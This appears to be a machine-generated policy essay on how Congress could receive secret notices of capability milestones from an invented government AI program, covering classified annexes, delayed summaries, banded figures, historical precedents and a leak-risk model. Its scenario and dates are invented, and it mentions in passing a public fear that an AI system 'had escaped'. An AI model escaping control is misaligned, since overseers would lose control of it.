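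The secret schedule has the legal force of a public law, so Congress could use it to forbid the hypothetical program to spend money on a successor until the inspector had reported. A rival who read the published act would not know about the restriction. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) bars the president from publishing the schedule unless another law requires it or it is necessary to carry out the budget. But voters can't see a rule their representatives have made, or tell if an agency breaks it.

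An exact public figure can also mislead. The same act gives the office that manages the intelligence agencies $678,853,000, plus further amounts that appear only in the schedule, so readers can't tell the total from the public figure. Congress at least mentions that the further amounts exist. Officials who publish part of a test result should likewise say that they have withheld the rest.

The intelligence bill now before the U.S. Congress treats two reports on AI differently. Section 702 would require an unclassified report on the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal attacks. That report "may include a classified annex," and officials would decide how much to put in it. Section 705 would require a wholly classified report every 180 days on novel uses of AI, covering any new use that an agency was considering for the coming year. It would have to list the tests that the agencies had run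 and those they still needed. A law on capability notices should specify which facts belong in each part rather than leave that choice to officials.

Representative Harrigan's proposed AGI amendment would require the Pentagon to explain, in the open part of its reports, every benchmark that its AI office missed. The annex would cover China, and neither part would give the highest capability level that an American system had reached. This could be fixed by adding a line to the annex that requires the Pentagon to state that level and the month in which testers confirmed it.

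Another clause in the amendment could interfere with delayed releases. It directs the AI office to consider borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for "Restricted Data," the legal category for nuclear weapons information. Such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it and is exempt from the normal rules on automatic declassification. If Congress treated AI capabilities the same way, the summary's release date might have no effect unless the law made an exception for it.

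The reporting schedule for inspectors general offers a model for delayed release. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires them to finish reports by the end of April and the end of October, each covering the six months to the end of the previous month. The agency's head then has 30 days to send the report to Congress and another 60 to make it public. An event on October 1 might therefore not become public until July 29, about ten months later, and an event on March 31 might take four months. This delay is close to the six months to a year for which the invented program's capability level would probably stay sensitive.

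Inspectors general's reports can't reveal classified information to the public, but officials can't use that restriction to withhold anything from Congress. Inspectors must also describe each audit they closed without publishing, so readers at least know how many they haven't seen. The law's timetable is more useful here than its list of required contents, which Congress amended in 2022. If an inspector finds a particularly serious problem, a faster track requires the agency's head to pass the report to Congress within seven days. The CIA's inspector general works under a separate law and writes classified reports, so a CIA program would need its own rule on publication.

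In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee publishes reports after the prime minister has reviewed them for secrets. Asterisks mark the deletions, and each report to Parliament must state whether anything was removed. Malik and colleagues used this as the model for the public version of their proposed 72-hour notice on autonomous cyber weapons. Officials would confirm to the committee that they had identified who authorised the weapon and weighed the likely harm. They would also describe the target and foreseeable side effects, but withhold the underlying evidence. The public would later get a summary without the secrets.

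The weakness is that the prime minister controls the timing. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, before a general election. He did not clear it until after the vote, and it came out in July 2020, once Parliament had appointed a new committee. A release date is much more useful if publication on that date is automatic and needs no one's approval.

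### Hiding when something happened

The timing of a secret notice can leak information, even to someone with no source in the room. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 5% chance in any given month that the program reaches a milestone, and knows that the committees' leaders hold a sudden secure meeting in 90% of the months with a milestone and in 10% of the other months, because of wars and spy scandals. In 1,000 months, there would be a meeting in 45 of the 50 months with a milestone and in 95 of the other 950. So when the analyst sees a sudden meeting, the chance of a milestone rises from 5% to 45 in 140, or 32%.

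If the committees met at the same hour every month, whatever had happened, the meeting would not change the 5% estimate. A fixed calendar removes the signal but can delay the notice by about three months if reports are quarterly, or a month if they are monthly.

A weekly delivery would be better. Every Monday a courier would bring each committee's security officer a sealed page from the program, which on most Mondays would report that no system had reached a new level. The regular schedule would keep observers from telling when a milestone had been reached, just as armies have long sent dummy radio messages so that listeners can't tell when the traffic is real. Fifty-two sheets of paper a year would cost very little, and no milestone would wait more than seven days. Members would hear about it at their next ordinary closed session. A recess would make this harder, since a chair who flew back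 to Washington in August to read the page would attract attention. The law could let the chair and ranking member read urgent pages in a secure room near home.

Every report to Congress should follow the calendar, whatever prompted it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams in a government project to report to its leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount or a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Reports triggered by compute growth or a new ability would arrive at irregular times. This hardly matters inside the program, where staff talk to one another all day. If Congress adopted the same three triggers, officials should put all the results in the next Monday envelope.

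The law should also prescribe a public sentence that is true whether or not a program has reached a milestone, because a change in routine wording can reveal as much as a new announcement. In a report published in January 2015, Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter, a secret FBI demand for customer records that doesn't need a judge's approval. The next report, in March 2016, left the statement out. Reddit's chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way, and readers inferred that the company had received such a letter. If officials published "no government system has reached a milestone" every six months, they would have to stop publishing it or lie once a system reached one.

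### Giving figures in bands

The rules on national security letters also show how to publish a number without revealing much. Since 2015, 50 U.S.C. 1874 has let companies under a secrecy order choose among several formats, which allow more precise numbers if the company reveals less about the kind of demand or how recent it was. A company can report every six months in bands of 1,000, starting with 0 to 999, with the different kinds of demand shown separately. If it gives less detail about the kinds, the bands narrow to 500. If it combines letters and secret court orders, it can use bands of 250, or bands of 100 in a yearly report that covers a period ending at least a year earlier.

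Companies may report the number of national security letters they receive only in bands. The lowest band always includes zero, so a company with no letters and a company with 40 can publish the same range. Twitter sued in 2014 to publish more precise figures, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2023, accepting that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries. The government publishes a yearly national total, which is safer because it doesn't show which companies received the letters.

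A secret AI program can't be concealed among many others in that way. If officials published the number of capability notices they sent each year in bands of five, starting with 0 to 4, a program that passed two milestones a year would never leave the lowest band, and rivals and voters would learn little. The yearly count would be useful mainly if it jumped, which might reveal that research had sped up sharply. Rivals may want to know that more than anything else, so officials should delay publishing the count too.

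Bands suit the delayed summary better. They let officials tell the public roughly how capable the model was without giving the score, which a rival could use to compare the program's progress with its own. But officials who wanted to impress or calm the public could change the band by choosing which tasks to count. The invented model's 62% falls between half and three-quarters, but counting the dropped tasks would put it just under half, in the band below. The sample summary should therefore also give the band for all 500 tasks. The committees need the exact counts in the annex, because they can't check the band without them.

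The letters law also sets a longer delay when a company receives its first secret court order for a new product. The company must leave that order out of its detailed reports for 540 days, presumably because targets would otherwise learn that the product was no longer safe to use. A similar rule for AI would set a longer delay for the first system to reach a new kind of milestone than for the next system to reach the same level. But 540 days, about eighteen months, is probably longer than the invented system's level would stay secret, so officials would need specific evidence to justify that delay.

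### How long to wait

The release date depends on how long each fact stays sensitive and how soon the executive will do something with the system that Congress can't easily undo. The public has to wait until a fact is no longer sensitive. If the executive acts before then, publication will come too late to influence the decision, and only a secret briefing can inform anyone outside the executive in time.

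In the invented case, testers confirm the result on December 10, 2026, and the successor's training starts on February 1. Suppose the committees need two weeks for the inspector's opinion, a week to question the testers and three weeks to negotiate a condition with the program. They would then need the notice by December 21, 42 days before training starts. A Monday envelope on December 14 would meet that deadline, and a quarterly report on December 31 would miss it by ten days. The committees may need more than 42 days, because the new Congress arrives in early January and they will have new chairs. The public summary comes out on October 1, eight months after training begins.

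Publication in October still has some value, because an official who knows that voters will read about the decision within a year has a reason to make one that looks sensible in public. But publication then won't stop anyone from training the successor in February, and a president who offers the committees a delayed summary instead of a briefing gives them very little.

Sometimes a fact stops being sensitive while outsiders can still influence the decision it bears on. The safety failures might stop being sensitive by March, if other developers report similar ones. If the program doesn't plan to give the model to other agencies until July, officials can publish a description of the failures in March, and outside researchers will have four months to explain what is wrong with the plan. The table gives the timing for four facts, with invented dates.

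| Fact | Sensitive until | Decision it affects | What legislators need | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | About October 2027 | Training the successor, February 2027 | Secret briefing by December 21, 2026 | October 2027 |
| Safety failures, without the prompts | About March 2027 | Giving the model to other agencies, July 2027 | The annex now, and outside comments before July | March 2027 |
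| Use against a foreign network | The operation ends or officials drop it | The operation itself | Secret briefing before it starts | After a review |
| Training method | 2028 or later | Seldom any | The inspector's opinion | Not in this summary |

Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, already directs officials to set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. They could mark the sample summary for declassification on October 1, 2027, and nobody would need to act that day. But a president can rewrite an executive order at any time, so Congress should put the date into law.

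### The Canadian rule for operations under way

Some secrets last as long as an operation does, so no one can predict when they will expire. For these cases, the Parliament of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) lets the committee, whose members come from both chambers, review any department's national security activity unless it is an ongoing operation and the responsible minister decides that a review would be "injurious to national security." Both conditions have to hold, so a minister can't refuse a review just because the subject is sensitive.

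The minister must also give reasons, so members know that something is under way and can argue about them in private. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the record of who authorised the operation within 72 hours, even if the minister postponed the review. The committee would then already have the record and could begin work as soon as the operation ended. Without that duty, it might have to reconstruct events from files the executive had kept to itself for years.

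Training, testing and improving models never really stop, so a minister might exploit the word "ongoing" by describing the whole program as one operation and postponing the review indefinitely. The law should let officials defer a review only for a particular use with a named target and an expected end date. The invented milestone would not qualify, because testers finished with it on December 10. If officials planned to use the model against a foreign ministry's network in March, they could defer questions about that network until the operation ended, but they would still have to tell the committee what the model can do.

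### The Smyth Report

Few governments have explained a secret program as fully, or as soon after revealing it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account that the army could publish once the bomb was no longer secret. President Truman approved its release on August 9, 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and newspapers had it for their August 12 editions.

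Groves's advisers wrote rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of several other conditions. It qualified if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it from what they knew plus the news that the project had succeeded. It also qualified if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if about 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Applying that last condition meant estimating how long a fact would stay secret, and officials could do the same for each sentence of an AI summary.

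The Smyth Report left out implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium that made the Nagasaki bomb work, and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Critics still thought it gave away too much. The physicist Leo Szilard believed it showed other nations which approach to take. It described several ways of separating uranium and producing plutonium. Even without a blueprint, a rival could save money by learning which ones the Americans had made work on a large scale. The Soviet government printed about 30,000 copies in Russian in early 1946. Soviet leaders already had better information from spies, but they could share it with only a few people, while any engineer could read the report.

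It is hard to say how much time this saved the Soviets, who would have built a bomb without the report. Szilard's complaint still matters for a summary of an AI program. A sentence such as "the program tried four approaches and the third succeeded" gives no technical instructions, but it would spare a rival three expensive mistakes.

Deleting a sensitive passage may have done more harm than publishing it. The first printing of the Smyth Report, the official 1945 account of the American atomic bomb project, mentioned that some products of fission can "poison" a reactor by absorbing the neutrons that keep it running. American officials removed the passage from the edition that Princeton University Press published soon afterwards. Soviet readers noticed the deletion and inferred that the problem was important. Once officials have released a summary, they should not change it, even if they regret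 including a passage.

The report also set a clear limit on what the project's scientists could say. They could discuss anything in it, but its text warned of severe penalties for disclosing more without permission. This worked better than the silence Truman imposed during the hydrogen bomb debate. If the invented program published its summary, its testers could then talk about the model's failures.

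The case is less reassuring about timing, because by the time the report came out, Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that the bomb worked. For the invented program, the success itself is the secret, so the summary has to wait until that secret has lost most of its value. Congress also had no say in what Smyth could include, so the report is a model for informing the public but not for oversight.

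### How the layers go wrong

Officials could move everything into the annex. A writer who is unsure whether a fact is sensitive has an incentive to classify it, because being too careful carries little risk to their job, and within a year the summary might contain only a title. The law should list the facts that must appear in the summary, such as the band, the planned use and the number of safety failures, and require officials to explain any omission to the committees in writing. Canada's committee follows a good practice with its own reports. When it removes a passage before publication, it leaves a short description of what the passage was about, so readers can tell whether a name or an entire argument is missing.

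Officials could also extend the delay repeatedly. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all government records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, unless the president certified that publication would cause identifiable harm. When the deadline arrived in October 2017, Trump postponed part of the release, and he and Joe Biden later granted several more extensions. Tens of thousands of pages came out only in March 2025, more than sixty years after the shooting. Each extension was lawful and probably looked reasonable to the agencies that asked for it.

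Officials should publish capability summaries by default. An extension should cover only the sentences that officials name, last no more than six months and need the agreement of both the chair and the ranking member of each intelligence committee. Officials would publish the rest on time, with a note saying that some sentences are missing and when they are due. The law on disclosing the yearly intelligence budget total already works a little like this. A president who wants to withhold the total must send the committees an unclassified statement that publishing it would harm national security, though the reasons can stay secret.

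A vague public statement can also cause more alarm than the classified details would. On March 22, 2024, the Canadian committee, NSICOP, gave the prime minister a classified report on foreign interference. He checks such reports for information that would damage national security, and the public version came out in June. It described some members of Parliament as "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign interference without naming them. For months, politicians and journalists argued about who the traitors were. In January 2025, a public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue reported that it had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament and that some of the committee's findings went further than the intelligence justified.

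The British Columbia voter who read the words in June could not tell whether they described a serious betrayal or a foolish conversation with a diplomat. "A government AI system has reached an advanced level" would be similarly unclear. A foreign government might take it to mean that the United States was close to a decisive weapon, and an American might think the system had escaped. Officials can prevent most of this by publishing the scale before any system has advanced on it. If everyone already knows that level three means "completes at least half of a fixed set of research tasks under supervision," readers will understand "level three" in the October summary to mean only that. The committees should also compare the summary with the annex before the release date, since they are the only outsiders who would notice if the summary sounded more dramatic than the annex.

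## A worked comparison of five ways to give notice

Only people who have read both the annex and the summary can compare them, and any of those people might leak what they read. Officials can estimate how much each extra reader matters with a formula they can check by hand, but nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose each person inside the invented program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the milestone in a year, whether to a reporter or to a foreign service. The chance that 100 such people all stay quiet is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90.5%, so the chance of a leak is 9.5%. When people learn the secret at different times, it is easier to multiply each person's yearly leak rate by the number of years that person knows the secret, add up the results for everybody, and call the total H. Then:

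chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

For the 100 insiders, H is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the formula again gives 9.5%.

The assumed rate for legislators and their staff is 0.005, five times as high, because they talk to reporters as part of their jobs and leave less of a trail. The higher rate strengthens the case for narrow notices, and it may be unfair, since the record of leaks doesn't show which branch leaks more.

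The number of insiders is also a guess. Perhaps 300 people in the program would know about the milestone, but the main comparison uses 100 because each additional person adds the most risk when few people already know.

Officials could tell nobody, the eight leaders, sixty people, or all 535 members of Congress. The sixty would be the forty or so members of the two intelligence committees and about twenty aides and advisers. The count is sixty, rather than a carefully chosen list of 48, because such lists tend to grow. Officials could also tell the eight leaders at once and the other 52 people six months later.

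| Who hears | H (one year, 100 insiders) | Leak within a year, 100 insiders | Leak within six months, 100 insiders | Leak within a year, 300 insiders | Leak within a year, 5,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the program | 0.10 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 99.3% |
| Eight leaders | 0.14 | 13.1% | 6.8% | 28.8% | 99.4% |
| Eight leaders, then 52 more after six months | 0.27 | 23.7% | 6.8% | 37.5% | 99.4% |
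| Sixty members and staff at once | 0.40 | 33.0% | 18.1% | 45.1% | 99.5% |
| All 535 members | 2.775 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 94.9% | Over 99.9% |

How much the sixty add to the total leak risk depends mostly on how many people already know. The chance that at least one of the sixty talks within a year is 25.9% in every case. That raises the total risk by 23.5 points if there are 100 insiders, but by less than a fifth of a point if there are 5,000, because an insider would almost certainly have leaked anyway. On these assumptions, the risk that the sixty add halves with every 693 extra insiders.

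If officials refuse to tell a committee something because it might leak, the committee should first ask how many people already know it. The officials may not be able to answer, since the FBI has complained that agencies often fail to identify everyone with access to a leaked secret.

Telling the 52 later cuts the yearly risk by about nine percentage points compared with telling everyone at once. But in the invented case, most of the committee members would hear about the milestone in June, months after the program starts training a successor on February 1.

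### When telling the sixty is worth the risk

Among 1,000 programs identical to the invented one, each with 100 insiders, about 235 more would suffer a leak within a year if every program told the sixty. If the notices also cut the chance of serious executive overreach from 20% to 15%, they would prevent 50 cases. Telling the sixty would then do more good than harm if a case of overreach is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as a leak.

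Whether serious overreach would be five times as harmful as a leak is a matter of judgement. A leaked annex might let a rival learn the AI's capability level months early and hurry its own program. Serious overreach might mean officials secretly searching Americans' records for people who had met reporters. Many people would consider the overreach well over five times as harmful, but someone who expected news of the milestone to provoke an attack on the data center would not.

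The table changes one assumption at a time. The break-even figure is the added leak risk divided by the reduction in overreach risk. That reduction is 5 points in all but the last two rows.

| Assumption changed | Leak risk, nobody told | Leak risk, sixty told | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 33.0% | 4.7 |
| The secret matters for six months | 4.9% | 18.1% | 2.6 |
| 300 insiders | 25.9% | 45.1% | 3.8 |
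| 5,000 insiders | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.03 |
| Insiders leak at 0.005 a year | 39.3% | 55.1% | 3.1 |
| Legislators and staff leak at 0.001 a year | 9.5% | 14.8% | 1.1 |
| Legislators and staff leak at 0.02 a year | 9.5% | 72.7% | 12.6 |
| Notice cuts overreach by 1 point | 9.5% | 33.0% | 23.5 |
| Notice cuts overreach by 10 points | 9.5% | 33.0% | 2.3 |

Officials and committees can lower the legislators' leak rate, for example by keeping the notice on paper in a guarded room. The effect of notice on overreach is much harder to estimate, and someone who thinks committees achieve almost nothing would reasonably reject the longer list.

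Telling only the eight leaders is the real alternative to telling all sixty people. It adds only 3.5 points of leak risk, so if the eight could prevent as much overreach as the sixty, there would be no reason to tell the other 52. Suppose instead that the eight would cut the risk of overreach by 1 point and the sixty by 5. Telling all sixty instead of the eight would then add 19.9 points of leak risk for 4 points less overreach, and the break-even would be 5.0. If the eight could cut the risk of overreach by 3 points, the break-even would be 10. Senator Rockefeller could not discuss the surveillance program with a lawyer or an engineer, which is a reason to expect little from the eight.

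The calculation also treats the size of the program and the danger of overreach as unrelated, which is probably wrong. With only 100 insiders, few people could refuse an improper order or report it. So small programs, where a notice adds the most leak risk, also most need an outside check. If a notice therefore cut overreach by 10 points instead of 5, the break-even would fall to 2.3.

### Leak rates in the public record

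The assumed rates are far above the average for people who handle secrets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 2,949,756 people with access to classified information on October 1, 2019. The Intercept found 71 leak referrals for that year, or about one for every 41,500 people with access. At that rate, telling the sixty would add about 0.14 points of risk instead of 23.5.

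Referrals are a poor measure, though, because they rise and fall with officials' anger about leaks. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016 and 104 a year in 2017 and 2018. Referrals probably also miss many leaks. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the 125 articles on the Senate staff's list appeared between January 20 and May 25, 2017. That is a pace of about 360 a year, three times the number of referrals in all of 2017, although some of the articles may have come from the same leak.

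The average is low mainly because most people with clearances never see anything a newspaper would want. If all three million leaked at the assumed insider rate of 0.001 a year, there would be nearly 3,000 leaks a year, so that rate makes sense only for an unusually tempting secret. For a subject already in the news, the rate may be too low. Newspapers described the November 2026 briefing on Alice Huang by the next evening. If 100 people had known its contents and each had a 0.005 chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak within a day would have been about one in 700.

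Known spies are much rarer than known leakers. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 67 Americans who began committing espionage-related offenses between 1990 and 2015, some of whom were leakers. That is two or three a year, or fewer than one a year for every million people with access, if the 2019 count of people with access is typical. Nobody knows how many spies escaped notice.

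### Grimes's estimate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes calculated leak rates from three scandals to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. For each scandal, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until somebody exposed it. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and calculated a leak rate per person from these figures.

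| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Even the FBI rate is only a quarter of the assumed insider rate, and the PRISM rate is about 1/245 of it. If everyone in the invented case leaked at the FBI rate, telling the sixty would raise the yearly risk from 2.4% to 3.8%, and the break-even would fall to 0.3. At the PRISM rate, the yearly risk after telling them would be 0.07%. Taken at face value, Grimes's figures strongly support telling the sixty.

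The figures may not fit a capability notice, partly because the headcount for a notice should include only the people who know. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although he thought far fewer people knew about PRISM, because he wanted to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives a rate of about 0.0004, a hundred times higher.

Another bias may work the other way, making the rates too high for secrets in general. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could use only exposed conspiracies, so the sample leaves out secrets that people have kept to this day.

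Hagen also thinks the three cases have too little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals, which makes the study an odd example of a secret. Snowden took risks that few employees would take. All three leakers were exposing wrongdoing, and an AI passing a test isn't wrongdoing. That removes one motive for leaking, but an official could still leak to boast, and a spy could still want the information.

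Secrecy can also succeed without being permanent, as Hagen notes. The invented program needs to hide its capability level for perhaps six months to a year, so a leak in the third year would do little harm. Grimes's formula treats any exposure as failure, which is reasonable for a faked moon landing but too strict for a capability milestone.

Grimes also made a mathematical mistake that matters when a group changes size. He applied the group's leak rate at the end of the period to the whole period. A reader, nmrqip (2016), showed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the paper's curves had the cumulative chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible. The same mistake in the plan to tell 52 people after six months would give a 33.0% risk instead of 23.7%. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the mistake by adding up the risk over time, as H does. His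 results for groups of constant size did not change.

The calculation here uses a plain sum, while Grimes uses the yearly chance that at least one person leaks. That chance can't exceed 1, so in his formula the risk of exposure within a year can't exceed 63%, however many people know. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, kept this feature and the lowest of the three rates when he adapted the formula for growing groups. The difference is modest for small groups, but for a very large group the plain sum is more believable, as the sailors' letters about the first hydrogen-bomb test suggest.

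### Hacked systems, useful leaks and harmless ones

The formula assumes that each person leaks or stays quiet independently of the others, but a hacker who breaks into the system holding the notice can read it however many people are on the list. Herbig warns that foreign governments can now steal secrets directly over computer networks, which may make spies obsolete. If the chance of such a break-in is 10% a year, the risk rises from 13.1% to 21.8% with eight readers and from 33.0% to 39.7% with sixty. If hackers are more likely to break into the program's own network, telling sixty readers adds less risk, because the rival may already have the secret.

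One leak can also lead to others. After one newspaper prints a story, other officials may confirm or correct details, and reporters will call everyone they think attended the briefing. The risk therefore probably comes in bursts, which a constant yearly rate can't represent.

The formula also counts every leak as a harm, but some leaks help oversight. The Senate Judiciary Committee learned of the warrantless surveillance program only because somebody leaked it. If the invented program's AI were misused, an aide would have a strong motive to talk, so leaks would be more likely when they would do some good. Officials who expected such a leak might also behave better. But the same leak could show a rival how capable the AI was.

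Some leaks reveal nothing that matters. In 1982 Stephen Hess, who studied government press offices, found that the State Department classified some clippings from foreign newspapers, according to *US LEAK-PLUGGING EFFORT TURNS INWARD*, an article in the CIA's files. A leak about the invented program might reveal only that it exists, which a rival could infer from the power lines. If half the legislators' leaks were like that, the sixty would add 12.6 points of harmful leak risk instead of 23.5, and the break-even would fall to 2.5. An insider could also leak the training method, which the sixty never see, so counting all leaks as equally harmful overstates the damage the sixty would do.
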